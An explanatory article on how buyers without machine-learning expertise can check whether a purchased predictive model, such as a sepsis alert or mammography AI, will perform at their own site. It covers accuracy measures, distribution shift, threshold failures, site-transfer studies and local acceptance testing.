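# How buyers without machine-learning expertise can detect that a purchased model will fail locally

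## What does it mean for a purchased model to fail locally?

A predictive model is software that scores how likely something is to be true of a case, for example that a chest scan shows a clot or that an invoice is fraudulent. A machine-learning model derives its scoring rule from many past examples, called the training data. Hospitals, cities and small firms often buy such models ready-made. The seller provides accuracy figures, which it usually obtained on other people's cases in other places.

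Those figures may not hold at the buyer's site. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports that the records company Epic scored its early sepsis alert at 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers measured 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model fails locally when its performance at the buyer's site falls below the level the buyer needs. It can therefore lose some accuracy in the move without failing, or fail a particular buyer even though it performs exactly as advertised. The MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, warns in *Planning for local validation and integrating a digital technology* that health services cannot usually deploy such products straight off the shelf. It asks them to check on local data that the product can process their cases and that it performs as expected when it does.

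### What the buyer has to go on

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who handle AI purchases in seven US cities. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves. Sellers often refused to show the cities the model or its training data, or to break accuracy down by demographic group, and commonly cited intellectual property. The performance figures sellers supplied came from their own private datasets, so cities could not use them to compare products. One privacy specialist described asking sellers for their R-squared value, a measure of statistical fit, but having nobody who could judge whether the answer was good.

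The problem is worse because cities had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system. Their ordinary software reviews covered security, ease of use and compatibility, but typically not whether the city's cases resembled those the model was trained on. Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, which skewed the sample towards large cities. Employees of the smaller cities felt less prepared, so the situation across all cities may well be worse than the interviews suggest.

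Health care buyers get more documentation, but it has many gaps. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), which draws on experience at a Canadian cancer registry, reports that off-the-shelf tools commonly lack an explicit description of the size or representativeness of their training data. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public files of 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had listed by August 2024. Only 505 reported a clinical performance study, and just over a third of those gave sensitivity and specificity, two basic measures of accuracy.

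Since January 2025, US hospitals have had a right to 31 facts about any predictive tool offered in their certified health-record software, including the data it learned from and how its developer validated it, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). A federal rule of October 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), revises the certification scheme, starting around the turn of the year. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule drops the requirement for these "model cards".

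The buyer is left with its own cases. Few of these are labelled, meaning that the correct answer or the outcome is known, and very few of the labelled cases may be positive. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports 22,673 usable mammograms and 130 cancers from two years of breast screening at six Swiss sites. A typical small buyer also has no data scientist to analyse the few labelled cases it has.

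### The measures, on one table of counts

Most models of this kind return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the model flags a case. Each labelled case then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is truly positive and whether the model flagged it. Suppose a buyer has 1,000 labelled cases, of which 200 are truly positive.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | All |
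|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that the model flags (180 of 200, or 90%). *Specificity* is the share of negative cases that it does not flag (720 of 800, or 90%). *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive (180 of 260, or about 69%). The *flag rate* is the share of all cases that the model flags (260 of 1,000, or 26%), which a buyer can calculate without knowing any outcomes.

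A lower threshold catches more of the positives and raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed positive does compared with a false alarm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate extensively on every patient with an estimated risk above 10% accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%. A seller's default threshold therefore reflects a judgement about these harms that the buyer may not share.

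The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so it does not depend on any one threshold. The 200 positives and 800 negatives in the table form 160,000 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the positive case scores higher. It depends only on the order of the scores, which cannot be worked out from the table's four counts. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for surgery. They add that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

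Now move the same model, with the same threshold, to a site where 2% of cases are positive. Of 1,000 cases 20 are positive, and the model flags 18 of them. Of the 980 negatives it flags 98. The positive predictive value is 18 out of 116, about 16%. In general, with *p* for the share of positives:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

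Staff at the first site see fewer than one false alarm for every two true ones. Staff at the second see more than five for every true one, even though the seller's "90% sensitivity, 90% specificity" is still correct. When positives are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on specificity. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at a Dublin hospital of a commercial tool that looks for unsuspected lung clots. Fewer than 1% of scans had such a clot, yet 78% of the tool's flags were correct because its specificity was 99.9%.

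A buyer who sees a poor positive predictive value should check the local share of positive cases before blaming the model. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* compared clinics on a summary measure based on positive predictive value and sensitivity. When the model scored poorly at a clinic, the cause was more often a low share of positive cases there than a failure of the model.

### How the buyer's cases can differ

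The calculation assumed that positive cases look the same at both sites, as do negative cases, and that only their proportions differ. A difference in proportions is one form of *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the cases a model was built or tested on and the cases it is used on. Researchers write X for the inputs and Y for the correct answer, and classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X,Y) has changed.

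The inputs may change. When a clinic replaces its scanner, for example, the same patients produce slightly different images. In the textbook version, called *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the probability of each answer given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. In the Swiss screening programme, the purchased AI's median score was 10 out of 100 on images from Siemens mammography machines, 8 on GE images and 3 on Philips images. The gap persisted after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and family history. Results can also differ between machines of the same brand. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that Google's mammography AI flagged 10.9% of cases from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% from an older one.

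The share of positives may change, for example from 20% to 2%. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on data with little disease and then used during an outbreak. In pure *label shift*, the share of positives, P(Y), changes, but what positive and negative cases look like, P(X|Y), does not. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC then stay the same, while positive predictive value changes. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that practitioners easily overlook this change because they are watching the inputs.

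The relation between input and correct answer may also change, which researchers call *concept shift*. Suppose a city buys a model that predicts which buildings will fail a fire inspection, and the council then tightens the fire code. The buildings and their records are the same as last year, but some that would have passed now fail. A revised hospital treatment protocol can have the same effect, according to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), because patients then have different outcomes from earlier patients with identical records.

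In practice, these shifts occur together when a model moves between sites. A scanner that renders the same tissue darker changes the inputs, and it may also change what a given shade of grey indicates. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* adds that a change in P(Y|X) can come from a changed mechanism, an unmeasured factor or the way cases were selected. These causes look the same in the data but need different repairs. A buyer without an analyst is unlikely to be able to tell them apart, so it is more useful to ask what has gone wrong with the output.

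### A wrong threshold, a poor ranking, or no output at all

A model that does badly at a new site may still rank cases well but use the wrong threshold, or it may rank them poorly, in which case no threshold will help. Kutlu and Çolak (2026) tested for this difference in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*. They developed eleven classifiers on recordings of children's hearts and applied them unchanged to two other collections. On each collection, they tried the standard threshold of 0.5, the one that had worked best on the original data, and the one that, in hindsight, worked best on the new data.

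On a mixed collection of mostly adult recordings, the highest AUROC was 0.738. Even a threshold chosen in hindsight raised the average of sensitivity and specificity by only about two percentage points, so the fault lay in how the models ranked the recordings. On a second, highly curated collection, the paper's own model had an AUROC of 0.985 but caught only 72% of abnormal hearts at the standard threshold. Using the threshold carried over from the original data, with no change to the model, raised that to 86%, with specificity at 98%.

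Kelly and colleagues found a threshold failure when they ran Google's mammography AI at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24. The AI did not influence any decisions, and its threshold had been chosen on mammograms from around 2016. It ranked cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods, but it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team moved the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, still higher than the first reader's at both services.

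A model can also raise too few alarms. Staff soon notice too many, but they may take too few as good news. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside alarm whose threshold, carried over to a new group of patients, was so high that almost no reading reached it, although the ranking was intact. In *ORDER-DR*, the sensitivity of an eye-screening threshold fell from 94% on the home data to 43% on another dataset.

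A misplaced threshold can be fixed by choosing a new one using local cases, if the product allows it. This can take a lot of data. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each screening centre. The buyer can't fix a poor ranking, so either the seller has to retrain the model or the buyer has to avoid using it on the cases it ranks badly.

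The Swiss programme had to consider both possibilities. Blum and colleagues first found that 23 was the best single threshold for all three machines, and then found the best threshold for each machine.

| Machine | Cancers | Sensitivity at 23 | Flag rate at 23 | Own threshold | Sensitivity at own threshold | Flag rate at own threshold | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
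| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% | 23.5% | 37 | 87.8% | 12.9% | 83.8% |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% | 22.7% | 30 | 90.5% | 17.2% | 95.2% |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% | 5.0% | 16 | 77.1% | 8.4% | 94.3% |

On Siemens images, the problem was mostly the threshold. Raising it nearly halved the number of flags and lost two of the 74 cancers. On Philips images, the AI performed much worse than the radiologists even with a threshold set specifically for Philips. The paper suggests that the model may have seen too few Philips images in training. An executive at the AI company had named Siemens, GE and Hologic as the main sources of its training images, but the company had published no details.

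The evidence for a ranking failure on the Philips machine is at most suggestive. It rests on 35 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval around the 77.1% runs from 60% to 90%. The comparison also favours the radiologists, because they had found 115 of the 130 cancers in the study. The thresholds maximise sensitivity plus specificity, which treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Van Calster and colleagues say this is almost never right in medicine. A lower Philips threshold might have found more of the cancers, but with more false alarms.

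Some cases get no score. Blum and colleagues started with 28,016 mammograms but had to exclude 4,256 because one site's machine was incompatible with the software until September 2023, and another 485 because of technical faults or incomplete images. The sensitivity figures don't reflect these exclusions, which make up about 17% of the total.

In Dublin, the clot-finding tool did not analyse 1,179 of 5,523 eligible scans, or 21.3%. It found 21 of the 32 clots on the scans it did analyse, a sensitivity of 65.6%. Three more patients had clots on scans that never reached the tool, so counting those, it found 21 of 35, or 60%. The share of scans left out varies a great deal between installations. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* reports that a commercial tool for the same task left out about 1.2% of scans.

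O'Herlihy and colleagues traced most of the Dublin gap to the hospital's own set-up, which failed to send certain heart and neck scans to the software. Only 38% of coronary scans reached it. The hospital fixed the fault after an exchange with the seller, near the end of the four-month study period. Other gaps are permanent, such as those in Google's mammography AI, which does not accept images of women with breast implants or images with missing views. Kelly and colleagues conclude that a screening service using it must keep a second human reader available for these cases.

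## How much does a medical model's performance change from site to site?

Researchers measure this in *site-transfer studies*, which test one model at several sites, or at a site whose data was not used to build it. Several teams have done this for the Epic Sepsis Model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. The model scores adult patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff when a score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses.

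### The first Epic model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, with the same fixed weights for every hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, and measured an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. About one flag in eight was correct. Staff often didn't need the alert, since only 183 of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

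Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the Michigan researchers replied that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he attributed the difference to how each side defined the onset and timing of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, while the Michigan definition also required clinical signs. Part of the gap between Epic's figure and the hospital's probably came from this difference in what counted as sepsis.

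The model also did badly in Houston. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) followed 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments during 2023. When they counted only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Over the whole hospital stay, the figures rose to 41.5% and 31.4%, but half of the alerts for septic patients came after the sepsis had begun. They suggest that Houston's mostly Hispanic and Black patients differed from those Epic had used to build the model, but they give no accuracy figures by group, so this remains a guess.

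*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across all outside tests. A comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One possible reason, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, is that sepsis is hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

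### Version 2 at four health systems

In 2022 Epic released a new model, built from many small decision trees, which a hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) at four US health systems. Michigan and Oregon each contributed one large teaching hospital that takes complex referrals. Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth contributed one large hospital in Cleveland that serves many poor and uninsured patients.

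All four sites had tuned the model on local data before switching it on. The researchers collected its live scores from the first day of use and applied the same definition of sepsis at every site. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at which the model would have caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
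| Share with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own three test sites. Michigan's result was just below that range and two of the other systems' results were well above it, so the seller's figure was fair this time. The new model also performed better everywhere than the first version, which was still running in the background on the same patients and had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

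The thresholds matter more in practice, because a hospital cannot safely copy its neighbour's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. With Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would have caught more cases but raised more false alarms. Local tuning did not remove this difference and may have added to it, since each site was in effect running its own version of the model, and scores on the 0 to 100 scale may not be comparable between versions.

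Michigan's positive predictive value was low because the model's specificity there was 83%. With Emory's specificity of 94%, Michigan's positive predictive value would have been about 30%, by the formula given earlier. A lack of sepsis doesn't explain the low value, since sepsis was more common among Michigan's patients than among Emory's or MetroHealth's.

The bottom row of the table covers patients who got no usable score. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit unless a complete blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, which removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The share of cases removed depends largely on how quickly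 a hospital draws and processes blood, which the model can't change.

Because the study tested the model in live use, the model's own alerts could make it look more accurate than it is. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. The effect is probably modest, because Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old model.

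### Counting patients or counting predictions

The table treats each encounter as one case, judged by whether the model raised an alert at any time before sepsis began. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a typical Michigan patient had 93 of them. Because staff receive alerts one at a time, it is also reasonable to treat each score as a case and check whether sepsis followed within a fixed period.

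Counted this way, the same model looks much weaker. With a four-hour period, its AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86 across the four systems, and its positive predictive value fell to between 2% and 4%. Staff would have to check 24 alerts at Emory, or 69 at Michigan, for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. With a twelve-hour period, they would have to check 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the system, and 4 to 8 if sepsis at any later point in the hospital stay counted.

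Tuttle and colleagues made the same comparison at three hospitals around Boston, using 31,951 hospitalisations from the late summer and autumn of 2024. They used the untuned model, which scored live patients without showing staff the results, and the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. The share of correct flags was 14.5% per patient but 4% per prediction, so staff would have seen about 24 false alerts for every true one.

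According to the paper, the per-patient figure overstates the model's performance because of how it was calculated. For patients who developed sepsis, the calculation used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but the median stay was under five hours, against nearly seven days for patients with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. When the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could mute a later correct alert.

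The 0.62 is not directly comparable with the 0.75 to 0.86 from the four-system study. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results, so the model's score doesn't benefit from sepsis being more common soon after arrival. The two studies also don't show how much local tuning helps. The untuned model's 0.86 per patient is in the middle of the range for the tuned sites, but the hospitals and patients were different, and Wong and colleagues had no untuned results for comparison.

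### How much of the difference is the model's?

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, also without showing staff the scores. They had trained it on about 250,000 of the group's own earlier encounters and tested it on 198,494 later ones. The AUROC for the main definition of sepsis was 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the two critical access hospitals, which are small and usually rural. Performance did not decline over the five and a half months of testing.

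The same study scored the model against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that US regulators use to judge hospital quality, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. With the same model and patients, changing the definition moved the AUROC by up to 0.09, almost as much as the difference between the best and worst of the four systems in Wong and colleagues' study. A buyer who compares a local result with the seller's has to check that both use the same definition of sepsis.

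The mix of patients has a similar effect. In the Mass General Brigham emergency departments, the AUROC was 0.92 among patients who went home and 0.75 among those admitted to hospital. Most patients who go home obviously do not have sepsis, and the more of them a hospital includes, the better its overall figure will be. This may explain part of MetroHealth's lead over Michigan, since half of MetroHealth's encounters lasted about five hours or less. Wong and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the model is better at recognising sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital. In Michigan 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% at MetroHealth and 72% at Emory.

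A model can therefore have a lower AUROC at a hospital with sicker patients even if nothing went wrong when it was moved there. The lower AUROC is still a local failure if the hospital needs the model for those patients.

### One product on three mammography machines

The Swiss breast-screening study holds more constant, because all three types of machine were used in one programme, with the same approach to reading and the same outcome records. With one threshold for all three, the AI flagged far fewer Philips images than Siemens or GE images, as the earlier table showed. Cancers that the programme had detected had a median score of 75 on Siemens images and 74 on GE images, but only 28 on Philips images, so many Philips cancers fell below the threshold. Of the 115 cancers found at screening, the AI missed 16, and 12 of those were on Philips images.

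Setting a separate threshold for each machine reduced the workload more than it improved detection. The overall flag rate fell from 18.6% to 12.7%, which was still twice the share of mammograms that radiologists had sent for joint discussion. Missed cancers fell only from 16 to 14, because the AI found four more on Philips images but missed two more on Siemens images. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, since Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to split the data and so chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms.

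The seller had licensed the product for all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first that the scores differed. Even with separate thresholds, a radiologist who sees a score of 28 needs to remember which machine took the image, because that score is unremarkable on one machine and typical of cancer on another.

### Thresholds set on the wrong cases

The Swiss programme could detect the problem only because it had labelled cases from each machine. A seller or buyer might instead set the threshold using whatever mammograms are available. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much this degrades the model's performance. The study, known as VAIB, used screening images from three Swedish regions, including 7,790 examinations of women with cancer and 38,509 of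 healthy women.

The team used a deliberately unrepresentative selection of cases to set a threshold for each of three AI systems, aiming for the system to find as many cancers as two radiologists reading the same images. They then applied each threshold to the cases it was meant for. The table shows the range, across the three systems, of the relative change compared with a properly set threshold.

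| Cases used to set the threshold | Cases it was applied to | Change in cancers found | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips images | GE images | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| GE images | Philips images | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Women aged 40–49 | All ages | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| Women aged 70–74 | All ages | −2% to −9% | −11% to −26% |
| All but the densest breasts | All densities | +6% to +7% | +27% to +35% |
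| Older healthy images, newer cancers | All years | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |

The mammography machine affected performance most. One system produced more than five times as many false positives as it should have when a threshold set for GE machines was used on Philips images. The systems also performed differently in two regions that both used GE machines, so matching the brand is not enough. Differences in model, software version and image processing may explain this, according to the paper. Performance also varied with the women's age, so buyers should be wary of a threshold set in a country that screens a different age group. Sweden, for example, invites women aged 40 to 74, while Britain starts at 50.

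Leaving out the densest breasts had no significant effect on the AUROC but raised false positives by about a third. A buyer who checked only the AUROC would have missed this increase. Some of the rows with more cancers found might also look better than they are, because the programme has to deal with the women it recalled unnecessarily.

All three Swedish systems did better on Philips images than on GE images, the reverse of what happened in Switzerland. The Swiss result concerns one product on one model of machine, so a buyer can't conclude from it that Philips machines are unsuitable for AI, or draw any other general rule about brands.

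Schurz and colleagues also found that how AI systems compare with radiologists depends on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to appear. When they counted only cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, the radiologists' sensitivity was 93% and they beat all three systems. With three years of follow-up, the radiologists' sensitivity was 54% and the systems matched them. The Swiss study had one year of follow-up, so it may understate the AI's performance relative to radiologists. The short follow-up does not explain why the AI did worse on one machine than on the others.

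The simulation assumed that AI would replace radiologists, and its effect sizes apply mainly to Sweden's screening programme and similar ones that screen every two years. Real mistakes in setting thresholds would often be milder than the deliberate ones simulated here, but it is easy to set a threshold with another machine's images by mistake.

### How often do models get worse on outside data?

Sepsis alerts and mammography could be unusually bad cases, so reviews of many models give a better idea of what is normal. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covered 86 imaging algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. Over 80% did worse on that data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic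 research* explains that "substantially" meant a fall of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could compare inside and outside results for 77 studies. A small loss was typical. Performance fell by 6% on average, and in 60 of the 77 studies the loss was 10% or less. The changes ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss.

Many models perform about as well at new sites. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes three models for a cancer of the eye whose AUROCs were 0.864, 0.885 and 0.849 in internal tests and 0.931, 0.880 and 0.861 on outside patients. The third model ranked the outside patients as well as before, but its predicted probabilities fitted them less well. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* found an average AUROC of 0.839 in internal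 tests and 0.830 in external ones. Google's mammography AI also ranked cases as well as before at the London clinics, where only its threshold was wrong.

Models for the same disease can differ widely in how their performance changes on new data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% on its original data to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, and a speech model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from elsewhere. A movement and handwriting model in the same paper dropped from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on a language group its developers had held back for testing. For early stomach cancer, *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy* reports a fall in AUROC from 0.97 to 0.89, though only four studies had used outside data and there were signs that weaker results had gone unpublished.

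Averages can hide this spread. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, the average sensitivity was 92% in studies with only internal tests and 90% in studies with external ones. But the 95% prediction interval for the external studies, the range in which the result of another such study would be expected to fall, ran from 32% to 99%. A buyer's own site is like that additional study, so the average is a poor guide to the result the buyer will get.

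These counts have some common problems. The lupus and kidney reviews compare one set of studies with another, so their averages do not show how the same model's performance changes when it moves to a new site. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers relied on the same few datasets, reported only the AUROC and often had patient groups that differed in ways they did not describe. Reporting only the AUROC is the most serious of these problems for a buyer, because it hides every failure caused by a wrong threshold. Most of the models in these reviews came from research papers, so it is harder to say whether finished commercial products lose more or less performance.

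### Should local tests replace outside ones?

If performance varies this much, a good result at another hospital may be of little use. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues draw that conclusion in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*. They use *external validation* to mean a test on one or a few outside datasets, after which people tend to call a model reliable everywhere. They want each site to test the model before using it and at regular intervals afterwards.

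In their view, many clinical models rely on how a hospital works, such as who orders which test and when, as well as on biology. They would not expect such a model to work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, and would be suspicious of one that did. Researchers, they add, often test models on whatever outside datasets are available, rather than on ones that resemble the places where the model will be used. An outside test also can't show whether a model is useful, because that depends on what local staff do when it raises an alert. They see Epic's decision to tune its sepsis model for each hospital as an admission that one version does not suit every hospital.

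They suggest testing the model on past patients, then running it on current patients without acting on its output. A hospital with no usable past data can go straight to the second step. They say even a small amount of local data can help to adapt a model.

The evidence on sepsis and mammography supports the proposal's case for local testing. Nobody could have predicted Michigan's threshold from Emory's, or the Philips scores from the Siemens ones. But this doesn't make outside tests dispensable. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) defend them as a check that a model has not merely learned the peculiarities of the place where it was built. They also found that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include one, so it is hard to argue that medicine relies on them too much. Futoma (2021) points out that knowing how well models carry over to other patients could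 help a hospital decide whether to trust a seller's product or build its own, a decision that comes before any local test.

Outside studies also reveal patterns that no single hospital could find alone. A study of nine hospitals showed that the first Epic model did worse where patients were sicker, a finding that a hospital with many cancer patients could have used before buying. Each of the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study could have tested the model alone, but without a shared protocol they would have had four definitions of sepsis and no way to compare results. The paper recommends both outside studies and local tests, and notes that many US health systems start using such tools without testing them locally.

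Youssef and colleagues borrow their scheme from software companies, which have engineers to monitor and retrain models continuously. Few small hospitals have such staff, and many have too few patients for the scheme. The two critical access hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months. Only 102 involved sepsis under the broadest definition, and 19 under the strictest. With so few cases, a small hospital is better off relying on larger studies of similar hospitals for evidence that a model can rank patients by risk at all. It can then use its own cases to learn what it can't from those studies, such as where to put the threshold and how many patients get no score.

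## How does a buyer test a model on its own past cases?

In an *acceptance test*, a buyer sets a pass mark, runs the product on cases the buyer has already handled, and accepts the product only if the results reach that mark. The MHRA, which regulates medical devices in the UK, calls local testing essential, although British law doesn't require it. It advises health services to plan the testing with the seller during procurement.

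A CE mark shows that a product meets EU rules, but Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet) warns hospitals that the mark doesn't guarantee good performance on their own patients and equipment. The directorate accepts a shorter test if a similar hospital with identical equipment and comparable procedures has already tested the product, but expects a more thorough one if the product will work with little human supervision.

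### What to get from the seller first

Published studies may give a buyer little evidence about a model. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence on 36 AI products that analyse images of the eye in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*. Regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States had approved all 36. Seven had no peer-reviewed study behind them and eight had only one. Manufacturers had funded or co-written 62% of the 131 studies. Only 27% of the studies named the version of the model, so a buyer often can't tell whether a published result came from the version on offer.

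The studies also left out much of what a buyer needs to compare its own patients with those in the test. They reported age for about half of the 192 patient groups and ethnicity for a fifth. When the reviewers asked the 28 manufacturers for missing details, 18 did not reply. Ong and colleagues point out that some manufacturers may have good evidence they never published, but a buyer can't assess unpublished evidence.

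The buyer therefore has to ask for the information directly, before the test.

| What to ask for | What the buyer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Sites, dates and devices behind the training data | See how its own cases differ, and avoid testing on cases the model learned from |
| Types of case that the product rejects, or that the seller left out of its own tests | Count them locally and decide who will handle them |
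| A list of the inputs the model reads | Check that each one exists at the moment of decision |
| The raw score for every case | Try other thresholds if the seller's is wrong |
| The seller's definition of a correct answer | Compare the local result with the advertised one |
| The version number, and notice before it changes | Know when an old test result no longer applies |

European buyers have particular reason to ask about devices. US approvals for eye products name the cameras that a clinic may use with them, but European and Australian approvals don't. Ong and colleagues found reports that several products performed differently from one camera to another.

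Some terms have to be in the contract. The US cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system, so a buyer in that position needs a trial period and the right to leave without penalty if the product misses the pass mark. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the seller's disclosures in the purchase agreement and again with every model update. Helsedirektoratet also wants hospitals to repeat all or part of their test whenever the seller releases a new version, so they need to know about each release.

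The contract should also commit the seller to a remedy. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) notes that a hospital can switch off a medical product that performs badly but can't retrain it, because only the manufacturer has the technical access and retraining has regulatory consequences. Three of the paper's four authors work for a device company, but the point holds for most bought software. If the seller will handle personal data during the test, European privacy law requires a data-processing agreement before the test starts.

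### What the law entitles a buyer to receive

US hospitals are still entitled to some of these facts, but only for a few more weeks. Companies must disclose 31 facts about predictive tools in certified health-record software, including who paid for the tool, its known risks and how the developer will maintain it. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that this requirement covers any predictive tool a company supplies as part of its certified product, even if another company built it. The requirement does not appear to cover tools that a hospital buys and installs separately.

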